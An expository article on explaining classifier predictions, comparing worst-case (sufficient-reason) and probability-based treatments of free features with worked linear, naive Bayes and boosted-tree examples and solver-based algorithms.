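# Worst-case and average-case treatment of free features in explanations of a classifier's prediction

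## What are fixed and free features?

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a finite number of classes. A bank's classifier might take a loan application and return "approve" or "reject". Developers usually train classifiers on past data, and the result is often too complicated for a person to follow from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain what classifiers return. One common kind of explanation is a short list of facts about the case, which leaves out the rest of the description. For example, an explanation might say that the bank's classifier rejected an application because the income was low and the applicant had missed two payments.

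The features listed in an explanation are its fixed features, and the rest are its free features. How much a reader can learn from the list depends on the assumptions made about the free features. Logic-based methods require the classifier to return the same class whatever values the free features take. Sampling-based methods require the same class for most values drawn from some probability distribution. The two requirements can yield different lists for the same prediction, even when the classifier has only five features.

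### Inputs, completions and counterexamples

A feature is an input variable, such as age or a test result, and its domain is the set of values it can take. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that takes the results of three pregnancy tests, each positive or negative. It computes a probability of pregnancy and returns "yes" when that probability is at least 0.90. A table with eight rows can list the class it returns for each combination of results. The definitions below depend only on this table, not on how the classifier computes the class.

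The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values, which Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, defines as the product of the features' domains. His example, a list of rules for recognising dolphins, has three features with two values each (gills, teeth, beak) and one with three (length), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 points. Numeric features make the space infinite, but a classifier often separates their values into only a few ranges. Darwiche describes a decision tree that tests age and body mass index and separates three ranges of the first and four of the second, so twelve combinations cover every case.

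The feature space includes every combination of values from the features' domains, even combinations that never occur in the world. An application from a nine-year-old with thirty years of employment is a point in the space if the domain of age includes nine and the domain of years of employment includes thirty. All such points count unless constraints exclude them. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) starts from the same definition and adds constraints that mark some points as impossible.

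The instance is the particular input whose prediction someone wants explained, though much of the literature uses the word for any input. Fixing some features at the instance's values and leaving the rest free gives a partial description. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) mark each gap with ⊥, so (1, 0, ⊥) stands for a person who has a car, has no house, and may or may not have a pet. A completion is a full input that fills the gaps with any values from the features' domains. This description has two completions, one with a pet and one without. A description with k free features of two values each has 2ᵏ completions, which is more than a billion when k is thirty. The instance is always one of the completions. A counterexample is a completion that the classifier puts in a different class from the instance.

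Saying that a prediction is "yes" because of certain values divides the features into fixed and free ones, but leaves open how the free ones are treated. Subercaseaux and colleagues, for example, put "because" in quotation marks and use it in two ways within a few pages. They apply it to three features that determine the class whatever the value of the fourth, and to a single feature that determines the class in all but at most one in a million completions.

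In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) give "because" a much narrower technical meaning. In their example, a classifier admits Susan to college. She passed the entrance exam, has high grades, is a first-time applicant and has no work experience. The exam and the grades guarantee admission whatever her other two characteristics, and no other minimal set of her characteristics does so. The classifier therefore admitted her because of the exam and the grades. Greg has low grades, but he passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam and the earlier application are enough to guarantee his admission, and so are the exam and the work experience. Since two separate sets guarantee his admission, Darwiche and Hirth make no "because" statement for Greg.

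### A five-feature example

Subercaseaux and colleagues also supply an example small enough to check by hand. The classifier is a linear model: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns "yes" when the total, the score, is at least 5. There are five features, each 0 or 1, with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, so the score is

5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅.

The instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Its score is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, and the prediction is "yes".

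Suppose an explanation attributes the prediction "yes" to feature 1 being 1 and feature 3 being 0. Features 2, 4 and 5 are free, so the score reduces to 5 + x₂ + 2x₄ − x₅ and there are eight completions.

| Completion | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 7 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the instance | 6 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | yes |
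| (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 8 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 7 | yes |

Seven of the eight completions keep the prediction. The exception, (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), differs from the instance only in feature 4. The mean score over the eight is 6, the same as the instance's own score, so the exception can't be detected from the mean. The mean score is a different quantity from the share of completions that keep the prediction. If the explanation lists features 1 and 4 instead, the mean is 5.5, still above the threshold, but three of the eight completions are classified "no". Subercaseaux and colleagues give the share for all ten pairs of features. It is highest for features 1 and 3, at 7/8, followed by features 1 and 4, at 5/8, and lowest for features 2 and 5, at 1/8.

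If the explanation also lists feature 4, the score becomes 7 + x₂ − x₅. The four remaining completions score 6, 7, 7 and 8, so the prediction stays the same for all of them. The table below adds features 1, 3 and 4 in turn. Subercaseaux and colleagues report the shares, and the scores follow from the weights.

| Fixed features | Completions | Share that keep "yes" | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
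| none | 32 | 1/4 | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 16 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

### Worst-case and average-case explanations

A worst-case explanation is a set of fixed features with no counterexample. Features 1, 3 and 4 form one, but features 1 and 3 do not, because at least one of their eight completions gives a "no". The worst-case score of a set is the lowest score for the predicted class that any completion reaches. In this model, a set is a worst-case explanation of a "yes" exactly when its worst-case score is at least 5. The score is 6 for features 1, 3 and 4, and 4 for features 1 and 3.

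An average-case explanation is a set of fixed features for which a random completion keeps the prediction with at least a stated probability. If f is the classifier, x the instance and z a random completion, the condition is

Pr[f(z) = f(x)] ≥ δ,

where δ is the threshold that the user chooses. The probability on the left is the precision. When each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, features 1 and 3 have a precision of 7/8, or 0.875. They are an average-case explanation at a threshold of 0.85 and fail at 0.95.

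A precision is hard to interpret without the distribution used to compute it. When features 1 and 3 are fixed, the only counterexample has feature 2 at 0, feature 4 at 0 and feature 5 at 1. If each of these values occurs independently with probability 0.1, the counterexample appears in one of every thousand draws on average, and the precision is 0.999. If each occurs independently with probability 0.9, the counterexample makes up 72.9 percent of draws and the precision drops to 0.271. The classifier, the instance, the fixed features and the worst-case verdict are the same in both cases.

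A worst-case explanation guarantees the class but not the size of the margin. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, study this for boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They define a "minimum confidence threshold" as the lowest confidence among all inputs that an explanation covers. This is close to a worst-case score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In their experiments, it was often well below the classifier's confidence in the instance itself. In the linear example, the margin does not shrink, because features 2 and 5 happen to have their least favourable values in the instance already.

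Both standards need some condition on length, since a list of all five features passes trivially: its only completion is the instance. An explanation is subset-minimal if dropping any set of features from it destroys the guarantee. It is smallest if no other explanation with the guarantee has fewer features. An admissions example from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, separates the two. An applicant has work experience and good grades, passed the entrance exam and is applying for the first time. Three worst-case explanations of the admission are subset-minimal:

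- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

Only the pair is smallest.

In the five-feature model, the same set meets both conditions. The score falls from 6 to 1 if only feature 1 changes, to 3 if only feature 3 changes, and to 4 if only feature 4 changes. Each of these features is by itself a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can flip the prediction if only they change, so a worst-case explanation must fix all three. Together they form the only subset-minimal worst-case explanation, and they satisfy even Darwiche and Hirth's strict sense of "because".

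### Two traditions and their names

Both traditions took their current form in 2018. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced rules that are a sufficient condition for a prediction "with high probability". For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a classifier labels as positive, the rule fixes the words "not" and "bad" and leaves the others free. The system finds such rules by running the classifier on randomly drawn variants of the instance, so its output is a sampled explanation, whose precision is estimated from the draws rather than computed exactly. The paper sets the required precision at 0.95.

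In the same year Shih and colleagues asked which features, once fixed, would guarantee that no change to the others could alter the decision. They called the answer a PI-explanation. PI stands for "prime implicant", the term in logic for a minimal condition that guarantees the truth of a formula. They described an anchor as "a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation". They also related both ideas to the same-decision probability, which Darwiche and Choi had proposed in 2010. This is the probability that observing the remaining features will not change the decision. It is always 1 for a PI-explanation and should be high for an anchor.

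In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018; conference version 2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva also reached the worst-case notion, but through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. They treated the prediction as the observation and the instance's feature values as the hypotheses, which gave them the abductive explanation. Their method applies to any model that can be written as constraints for an automated reasoning program, whereas Shih and colleagues had worked with Bayesian network classifiers.

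In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth introduced a third name by renaming PI-explanations "sufficient reasons". *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) confirms that the three terms correspond. Authors differ, however, on whether the set must be minimal. Most use these names only for subset-minimal sets, and Marques-Silva calls a set that has the guarantee without being subset-minimal a "weak" abductive explanation, but Subercaseaux and colleagues call any set with the guarantee a sufficient reason. Average-case explanations are called "probabilistic sufficient reasons", "δ-sufficient reasons" or "δ-relevant sets".

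Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied both approaches to a small boosted-tree classifier of animals, with a pit viper as the instance. Anchors, an average-case method, produced the rule that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions, and the classifier labels it an amphibian. The worst-case explanation they computed for the viper lists six features, including the tail and the absence of legs, and the toad does not fit it.

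Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, present the worst-case definition as the special case δ = 1 of the average-case one. This is exact when all completions are equally likely, because each then has a nonzero probability. It can fail under other distributions. For example, if the completions are drawn from data in which feature 4 is never 0, fixing features 1 and 3 gives a precision of 1, even though (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) is still a counterexample.

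## Why require the prediction to hold for every value of the free features?

A worst-case explanation allows no counterexample at all, however rarely that counterexample would turn up in practice. To state this exactly, let f be the classifier, x the instance, S the set of fixed features and 𝔽 the feature space. Then S is a worst-case explanation when

for every z in 𝔽: if zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(z) = f(x).

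The "if" part picks out the completions, and the "then" part requires each of them to have the instance's class.

### The condition as a rule, a proof and a game

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) write the condition as an if-then rule in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. For the five-feature model, the rule is that if feature 1 is 1, feature 3 is 0 and feature 4 is 1, then the prediction is "yes". The rule gives the same prediction for three inputs other than the instance, and someone who has one of those inputs can apply the rule without running the classifier.

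The condition is also a claim of logical entailment. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, require the fixed values and a logical description of the model to entail the prediction, meaning that no different prediction is consistent with them. With features 1, 3 and 4 fixed, a "no" would need 7 + x₂ − x₅ < 5, or x₂ − x₅ < −2. This is impossible because each feature is 0 or 1, so the prediction is guaranteed. With only features 1 and 3 fixed, a "no" needs x₂ + 2x₄ − x₅ < 0. The only solution, x₂ = x₄ = 0 and x₅ = 1, is the counterexample.

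The requirement "for every z" can also be read as a game. An explainer chooses which features to fix, an opponent sets the rest, and the explainer wins if the predicted class stays the same. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) uses a graded version that limits how many features the explainer may fix. The opponent looks for the smallest change to the other features that flips the prediction, and the explainer tries to make that change as large as possible. In the five-feature model, an explainer who may fix only two features must leave at least one of features 1, 3 and 4 free, and the opponent wins by changing that feature alone. An explainer who may fix three can choose 1, 3 and 4, and the opponent then cannot win.

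### Distributions, refutations and opponents

One argument for the condition is that it needs no estimate of how often inputs occur. A set S is a worst-case explanation exactly when its precision is 1 under every distribution. If S has no counterexample, no distribution can produce one, and if it has one, a distribution that puts all its weight on that counterexample gives S precision 0. A bank that trains its classifier in one region and then lends in another can therefore keep using the same explanations. Weaker guarantees often depend on a particular distribution. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) proves that its algorithm finds short explanations with high precision, but the proof assumes binary features and a uniform distribution, which the paper lists as its main limitation.

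*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) objects that formal methods do assume that the features are independent and uniformly distributed. The claim about uniformity seems wrong, since reweighting the completions never changes whether the prediction holds for all of them. The claim about independence is more accurate, because the condition covers every combination of values, including any that never occur. The condition also depends on the domains chosen for the features. If feature 5 could run from 0 to 3, fixing features 1, 3 and 4 would leave a completion with a score of 7 − 3 = 4, and the guarantee would fail. The worst-case approach therefore still needs an assumption about which inputs are possible, though not about how frequent they are.

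A second argument is that anyone can refute a false worst-case claim with a single input. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that low income and two missed payments were enough for the rejection. If this is a worst-case claim, one approved applicant with the same income and two missed payments disproves it. If the bank claims only a precision of 0.95, it can reply that the approved applicant belongs to the other 5 percent, and checking the claim then requires counting or sampling inputs. A 2019 tool by Ignatiev and colleagues runs this kind of test on explanations from any source. It either proves an explanation correct for the whole feature space or returns a counterexample, and it can list many counterexamples to show when the explanation fails.

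Confirming a true claim is harder than refuting a false one. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) cites a proof that testing the condition over the whole feature space is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample proves that the condition fails, but no known method quickly confirms every case where it holds. Testing it on a sample of m inputs with n features takes time proportional to m × n, but the guarantee covers only the sample. A reader who can't repeat the full search has to trust the software that did it. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes early work on certifying computed explanations, which would reduce the need for that trust.

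The game shows why the requirement matters for unusual and hostile inputs. When features 1 and 3 are fixed, a random completion keeps the prediction seven times in eight, but an opponent who knows the model will always choose the one that changes it. High precision therefore does not protect against someone who selects the inputs. Marques-Silva links this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a prediction. If the size of the alteration is unlimited, a set of features can flip the prediction exactly when some adversarial example alters only those features. Given a worst-case explanation, every adversarial example must therefore change at least one of the fixed features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal worst-case explanation.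 In the five-feature model, features 2 and 5 belong to neither.

This protection covers only the free features. An attacker who can falsify feature 4 can still flip the prediction, and could learn from a published explanation which feature to target. Marques-Silva argues that explanations without rigorous guarantees are "at best problematic" in high-risk and safety-critical uses. This argument is persuasive where someone has a motive to search for exceptions or where one exception could do serious harm. It is weaker for a clerk who sees routine cases that resemble past ones, because the guarantee requires a longer list of features and the clerk may never see the inputs it rules out.

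### Duality with contrastive explanations

A worst-case explanation answers the question "Why this prediction?", and a contrastive explanation answers "Why not another?". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes them by what stays equal. A worst-case explanation holds with "selected things being equal", so the features it lists stay fixed and all others may vary. A contrastive explanation concerns a change to the features it lists, with "all other things being equal".

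A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does the same. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the subset-minimal worst-case explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each kind of explanation determines the other. They derived this from Raymond Reiter's 1980s result about diagnosing faults.

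If some contrastive explanation C shares no feature with S, changing the features in C can flip the prediction while every feature in S keeps its value, so S has a counterexample. Conversely, any counterexample to S differs from the instance only in features outside S, and the changed features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. Fixing the features in S therefore guarantees the prediction exactly when S shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation.

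In the five-feature model, the only contrastive explanations are {1}, {3} and {4}, because changing feature 2 or 5 can only raise the score. The only minimal set that shares a feature with each of them is {1, 3, 4}. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a feature with {1, 3, 4} are {1}, {3} and {4}.

A textbook example in the 2020 paper has more structure. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item:

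- The user skips anything long.
- The user reads a short item that starts a new thread.
- The user reads a short follow-up if the author is known and skips it if the author is unknown.

The fourth feature, the place of reading, has no effect. The instance is a short item in a new thread by a known author, read at work, and the prediction is "reads". Changing the length flips the prediction. So does changing the thread and the author together, though neither does so alone. The contrastive explanations are therefore {length} and {thread, author}. By duality, the worst-case explanations are their minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}. Ignatiev and colleagues list only {length, thread} and conclude from inspecting the four-leaf tree that no other worst-case explanation exists. But {length, author} is also enough, because the user reads a short item by a known author whether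 it is new or a follow-up.

Darwiche and Ji combine both kinds of explanation in one formula, the "complete reason" for a decision. In the reading example, the formula is "short and (new thread or known author)". Its minimal sufficient conditions are the two worst-case explanations. Its minimal necessary conditions, "short" and "new thread or known author", correspond to the two contrastive explanations.

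Unlike an average-case list, a worst-case list is guaranteed to include at least one feature from any change that flips the prediction. For example, a reader given only features 1 and 3 has no reason to look at feature 4, even though the two features have a precision of 7/8.

A contrastive explanation guarantees little, since it needs only one changed input that flips the prediction. The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues strengthens it by requiring the changed prediction to hold for every value of the free features. Their "conjunctive counterfactual explanation" gives some features new values, holds others at their old values, and guarantees a different class whatever values the rest take. In the five-feature model, the three single changes require different numbers of other features to be held fixed. Setting feature 1 to 0 caps the score at 3, so the prediction is "no" for any values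 of the other four. If feature 3 changes to 1, the score can still reach 5, and "no" is certain only if feature 2 stays at 0 or feature 5 stays at 1. If feature 4 changes to 0, "no" is certain only if feature 2 stays at 0 and feature 5 stays at 1.

### Does "because" allow exceptions?

People often say "because" without meaning to rule out exceptions. A doctor may say that a patient developed lung cancer because he smoked, although most smokers never develop it. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020) bases its model of explanation on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abduction. In that model, people may consider necessity and sufficiency when judging a candidate explanation, but they need not, and the explanation they prefer always remains tentative. Huang and Marques-Silva trace abductive explanations of classifiers to Peirce as well, but this logical version of abduction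 replaces the tentative judgement with entailment.

Bassan and colleagues report a common criticism that the absolute condition can make explanations too large or uninformative. An example from Subercaseaux and colleagues seems to support this criticism. Their model has a thousand features, each 0 or 1. The first has weight 1,000 and the others have weight 1, and the prediction is "yes" when the score is at least 1,250. In the instance, every feature is 1. If only the first is fixed and each of the others is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the prediction stays "yes" with a probability of at least 0.999999, so it sounds pedantic to deny that the prediction is "yes" because of feature 1.

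The reply is that everyday exceptions are tolerable when speaker and listener share a sense of what is normal. A doctor and a patient, for example, both know roughly what else affects health. Someone reading an explanation of a classifier may not know which feature values are normal, and the figure of 0.999999 depends on them. The model returns "yes" only if at least 250 of the other 999 features are 1. If each feature is set by a fair coin flip, about 500 will be. But if each is 1 only a tenth of the time, as might happen when features record which words occur in an email, the expected number is about 100. The model then almost always returns "no", so the same explanation would be wrong nearly every time.

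The objection does show that a condition can have exceptions and still count as an explanation. But anyone who gives such an explanation has to tell the listener which distribution makes the exceptions rare, which is unnecessary for a worst-case explanation.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A worst-case explanation describes the classifier, whose predictions may be wrong. Even if a bank's model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, an explanation of that rejection can be free of counterexamples. Chagas and colleagues, whose experiments on boosted trees appear below, explained only models that scored at least 0.90 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, but the logical guarantee would also have held for a poor model.

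The guarantee also doesn't single out one explanation. The applicant in Shih and colleagues' admissions example had three subset-minimal ones. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a single instance can have exponentially many such explanations, even when the tree is shallow, and concludes that deriving just one "is not informative enough". In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), Biradar, Izza and colleagues add that the full list may be too long for anyone to understand, and propose combining the explanations into importance scores.

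The five-feature model also has this problem for a different instance, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), which has the highest possible score, 8. Four subset-minimal sets of features guarantee its "yes": {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Only feature 1 appears in all four. A reader who sees only the first set might conclude that feature 4 played no part.

The guarantee covers only the class, so these sets also differ in how close they let the score get to the threshold of 5. The instance scores 8, but the worst-case score is 6 for {1, 3, 4} and exactly 5 for the other three sets.

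### Confidence-aware explanations

In June 2026, Chagas and colleagues proposed explanations that guarantee a minimum confidence as well as the class. The user sets a score τ, and every completion must score at least τ for the positive class, or at most τ for the negative class. The algorithm starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step an optimiser finds the completion closest to the decision boundary, and the feature stays free only if that completion meets τ. Setting τ at the boundary gives an ordinary worst-case explanation. No explanation can guarantee more confidence than the instance has, because the instance is one of the completions.

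For the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), requiring a score of 6 leaves {1, 3, 4} as the only three-feature explanation. An explanation needs four features for a score of 7 and all five for a score of 8.

The experiments used XGBoost, a common program for training boosted trees, on four public two-class datasets. For each dataset, the researchers explained 100 randomly chosen instances from each class. They computed an ordinary explanation and then three confidence-aware ones, with τ at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the instance's score. They converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, with the decision boundary at 0.5. The table gives the means for instances of the positive class. Each cell after the second column shows the lowest confidence among the completions, followed by the number of fixed features.

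| Dataset (features) | Confidence in the instance | Ordinary | τ at 25% | τ at 50% | τ at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59; 3.52 | 0.70; 4.03 | 0.77; 4.38 | 0.81; 5.29 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58; 4.86 | 0.71; 5.06 | 0.79; 5.60 | 0.84; 6.69 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62; 3.30 | 0.91; 4.65 | 0.97; 6.03 | 0.99; 8.03 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52; 13.25 | 0.71; 15.15 | 0.83; 17.45 | 0.89; 19.12 |

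Ordinary explanations lose most of the model's confidence because the algorithm keeps freeing features as long as the predicted class holds, which tends to use up the instance's margin. On Spambase, a set of emails labelled as spam or not, the average instance has a confidence of 0.92, but its explanation also covers inputs at 0.52, where the model barely favors the predicted class. For the negative class, confidence similarly falls from 0.94 for the instance to 0.52 for the ordinary explanation, and the 75 percent threshold restores it to 0.91. Some of the low-confidence completions may be combinations of feature values that never occur, in which case these figures overstate the loss in practice.

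Chagas and colleagues call the added length modest relative to the number of features in the dataset. The strictest threshold adds about 10 percent of that number for Spambase. Relative to the explanations a person would otherwise read, the Spambase lists grow by 44 percent and the positive-class Mushroom lists more than double. The 25 percent threshold seems a better trade-off. For the positive class of Adult, a set of census records, it raises the guaranteed confidence from 0.58 to 0.71 and adds only a fifth of a feature on average.

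An explanation can sometimes give a stronger guarantee without fixing more features. The researchers found such explanations for between 1 percent of instances (the positive class of Mushroom) and 34 percent (the negative class of MAGIC and the positive class of Spambase). A better explanation need not contain all the features of the old one. For one Adult instance with a confidence of 0.98, the ordinary explanation fixed five features and guaranteed a confidence of 0.51. The confidence-aware one fixed six and guaranteed 0.89, but it dropped occupation and age and added capital loss, weekly hours and marital status. A user who saw only the first explanation would not know that a six-feature explanation gave a much stronger guarantee.

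## How is the worst case over the free features found?

Researchers calculate the worst-case score from the structure of the classifier, or have a solver search for a completion that changes the class, because dozens of free features have too many completions to check one by one. For linear classifiers the calculation is exact and takes microseconds. For tree ensembles and neural networks, exact answers take much longer to compute, and fast methods give only a bound on the worst-case score.

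### Linear classifiers

In a linear classifier, each feature adds the same amount to the score whatever values the other features have. The worst completion therefore gives every free feature the value that adds least. In the five-feature model with features 1 and 3 fixed, features 2 and 4 each add at least 0 and feature 5 adds at least −1, so the lowest score is 5 − 1 = 4. Finding the lowest score this way takes one comparison per free feature instead of one check per completion.

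In their 2020 paper, Marques-Silva and colleagues use this fact to find a smallest explanation. They place the decision threshold at 0, so that the instance's class is the one with a positive score, and define three quantities:

- The slack Γ is the instance's score, which is also its distance above the threshold.
- The possible loss δⱼ of feature j is its contribution at the instance's value minus its lowest possible contribution. It is never negative.
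- The threshold Φ = Σδⱼ − Γ is how far the score would fall below 0 if every feature took its worst value.

If the features in S are fixed, only the others can lower the score, so the worst-case score is

Γ − (sum of δⱼ over the free features) = (sum of δⱼ over the fixed features) − Φ.

The set S is therefore a worst-case explanation exactly when the losses of its features add up to more than Φ. To use as few features as possible, the greedy rule fixes features in decreasing order of loss and stops as soon as the sum exceeds Φ.

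An exchange argument proves that no explanation is smaller than the greedy set. Suppose a smallest explanation omits the feature with the largest loss. Replacing one of its features with that one cannot reduce the sum, so the new set is still an explanation and has the same size. Repeating the swap for the next largest loss, and so on, produces the greedy set. Every feature here counts equally toward the size, unlike in the knapsack problem, where items differ in both weight and value and choosing among them under a limit is hard in general.

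For the instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) of the five-feature model, the losses are 5, 0, 3, 2 and 0, which sum to 10. The score of 6 is 1 above the threshold, so Φ = 10 − 1 = 9. Because this model returns "yes" even at exactly 5, the losses of the fixed features only have to reach 9, not exceed it. Features 1 and 3 give 8, which is too low, and adding feature 4 gives 10, which is enough.

The greedy set also has the highest worst-case score of any set of its size, because the features it leaves free have the smallest losses. For example, on the instance (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), the rule chooses {1, 3, 4} over the two other explanations with three features.

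A numeric feature's worst value is the lower end of its range if its weight is positive and the upper end if its weight is negative. The loss is the absolute value of the weight times the distance from the instance's value to that end. The explanation then needs only a one-sided condition. For example, it can require an income of at least 30,000, since a higher income would only raise the score.

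### Four radio stations and a listener's age

The same method applies to a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, the classifier predicts whether a listener is young or older from whether they like each of four radio stations. The listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4. Each answer contributes the logarithm of its probability among young listeners minus the logarithm of its probability among older ones.

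| Answer | Probability if young | Probability if older | Contribution | Contribution of the opposite answer | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 |
| dislikes station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.95 | −2.95 | 5.90 |
| likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| dislikes station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

Only a tenth of listeners are young, which adds −2.19 and brings the total to Γ = 2.56, so the prediction is "young". The losses sum to 14.82, so Φ = 14.82 − 2.56 = 12.26. Fixing station 1 gives 6.43, which is less than Φ. Fixing station 2 as well gives 12.33, which is just above Φ. The explanation is that the listener likes station 1 and dislikes station 2, and the other two answers can be anything.

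Changing station 3 can't lower the score, because the listener already likes it and liking it counts against being young. Changing station 4 could lower the score by 2.49, just under the slack of 2.56, so the guarantee narrowly holds. The classifier gives this listener a probability of about 0.93 of being young, but the probability is about 0.51 for someone who agrees on stations 1 and 2 and likes stations 3 and 4.

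The method is fast enough to compute every explanation of a prediction as well as a smallest one. To list them all, the program decides on features from largest loss to smallest and abandons a branch when even fixing all the remaining features could not bring the sum above Φ. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran it on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets and 94,174 instances. It listed up to a million explanations per instance and never took more than 12 seconds. An earlier program, based on the work of Shih and colleagues, first compiles the classifier into a diagram. Compilation finished for only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

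For linear models, covering every completion takes far less time than sampling some of them. A single explanation covering them all took at most a few tens of microseconds, whereas Anchors, which samples completions, took 1.55 seconds on average.

### When the lowest contributions conflict

The sum of the lowest contributions equals the worst-case score only if a single input can produce all of them. In a tree ensemble or a neural network, several parts of the model depend on the same feature, and their lowest outputs may require different values of that feature.

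*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model adds the outputs of two parts. The first depends on features 1 and 2, and the second on features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are fixed. If feature 2 is 0, the parts give −2 and 3. If it is 1, they give 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so the prediction cannot change. But adding each part's lowest output gives −4, because that sum uses feature 2 as 0 in the first part and as 1 in the second.

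Boosted trees have the same problem. *Sufficient Reasons*, a page about PyXAI, a software library for explaining models, describes three trees over four features, A₁ to A₄. The prediction is positive when the trees' total is above 0, and the explanation fixes A₁ and A₄. The trees also test one condition on A₂ and one on A₃. Both conditions are true for the instance, but since A₂ and A₃ are free, each can be true or false, which gives four cases.

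| Condition on A₂ | Condition on A₃ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| false | true | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| true | false | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| true | true | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The worst-case score is 0.3, so the explanation is valid. The trees' separate minima are −0.3, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to −0.4, but no input reaches this sum because tree 1 reaches its minimum only when the condition on A₂ is true, and tree 3 only when it is false.

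The sum of the minima is a lower bound on the worst-case score, because each part gives at least its own minimum in the worst completion. *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to define "tree-specific" explanations, which must keep the prediction even when each tree gives its own worst output. PyXAI computes these much more easily than exact explanations, but they may contain features that an exact method would drop. In the example, fixing only A₁ and A₄ fails the test. If A₂ is fixed as well, the minima become −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and their sum of 0.3 passes.

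An exact method has to make all the trees use the same input. The 2019 tool of Ignatiev and colleagues does this by translating the ensemble into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values that meet all the constraints or proves that none exist. Each condition becomes a true-or-false variable shared by every tree that tests it. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf becomes an if-then constraint. For example, one tree in their animal classifier tests only for a tail, which gives two constraints: the output is −0.0547 if there is a tail and 0.0079 if there is none. Further constraints add up the outputs for each class.

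To test an explanation, the tool adds constraints that set the fixed features to their values and require that the model predicts a different class. Any solution is then a counterexample. Chagas and colleagues also write boosted trees as arithmetic constraints of this kind.

### The deletion loop

A solver tests one set of fixed features at a time, but n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The standard way to find a subset-minimal explanation needs only n tests. Ignatiev and colleagues describe it as a loop:

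1. Fix every feature at the instance's value.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for a counterexample.
3. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If it proves that there is none, leave the feature free.
4. Go on to the next feature, until each has had one turn.

Each feature needs to be tested only once. If freeing a feature produces a counterexample, that input differs from the instance only in that feature and features freed earlier. Those earlier features stay free, so the same input would be a counterexample to any later attempt to free the feature.

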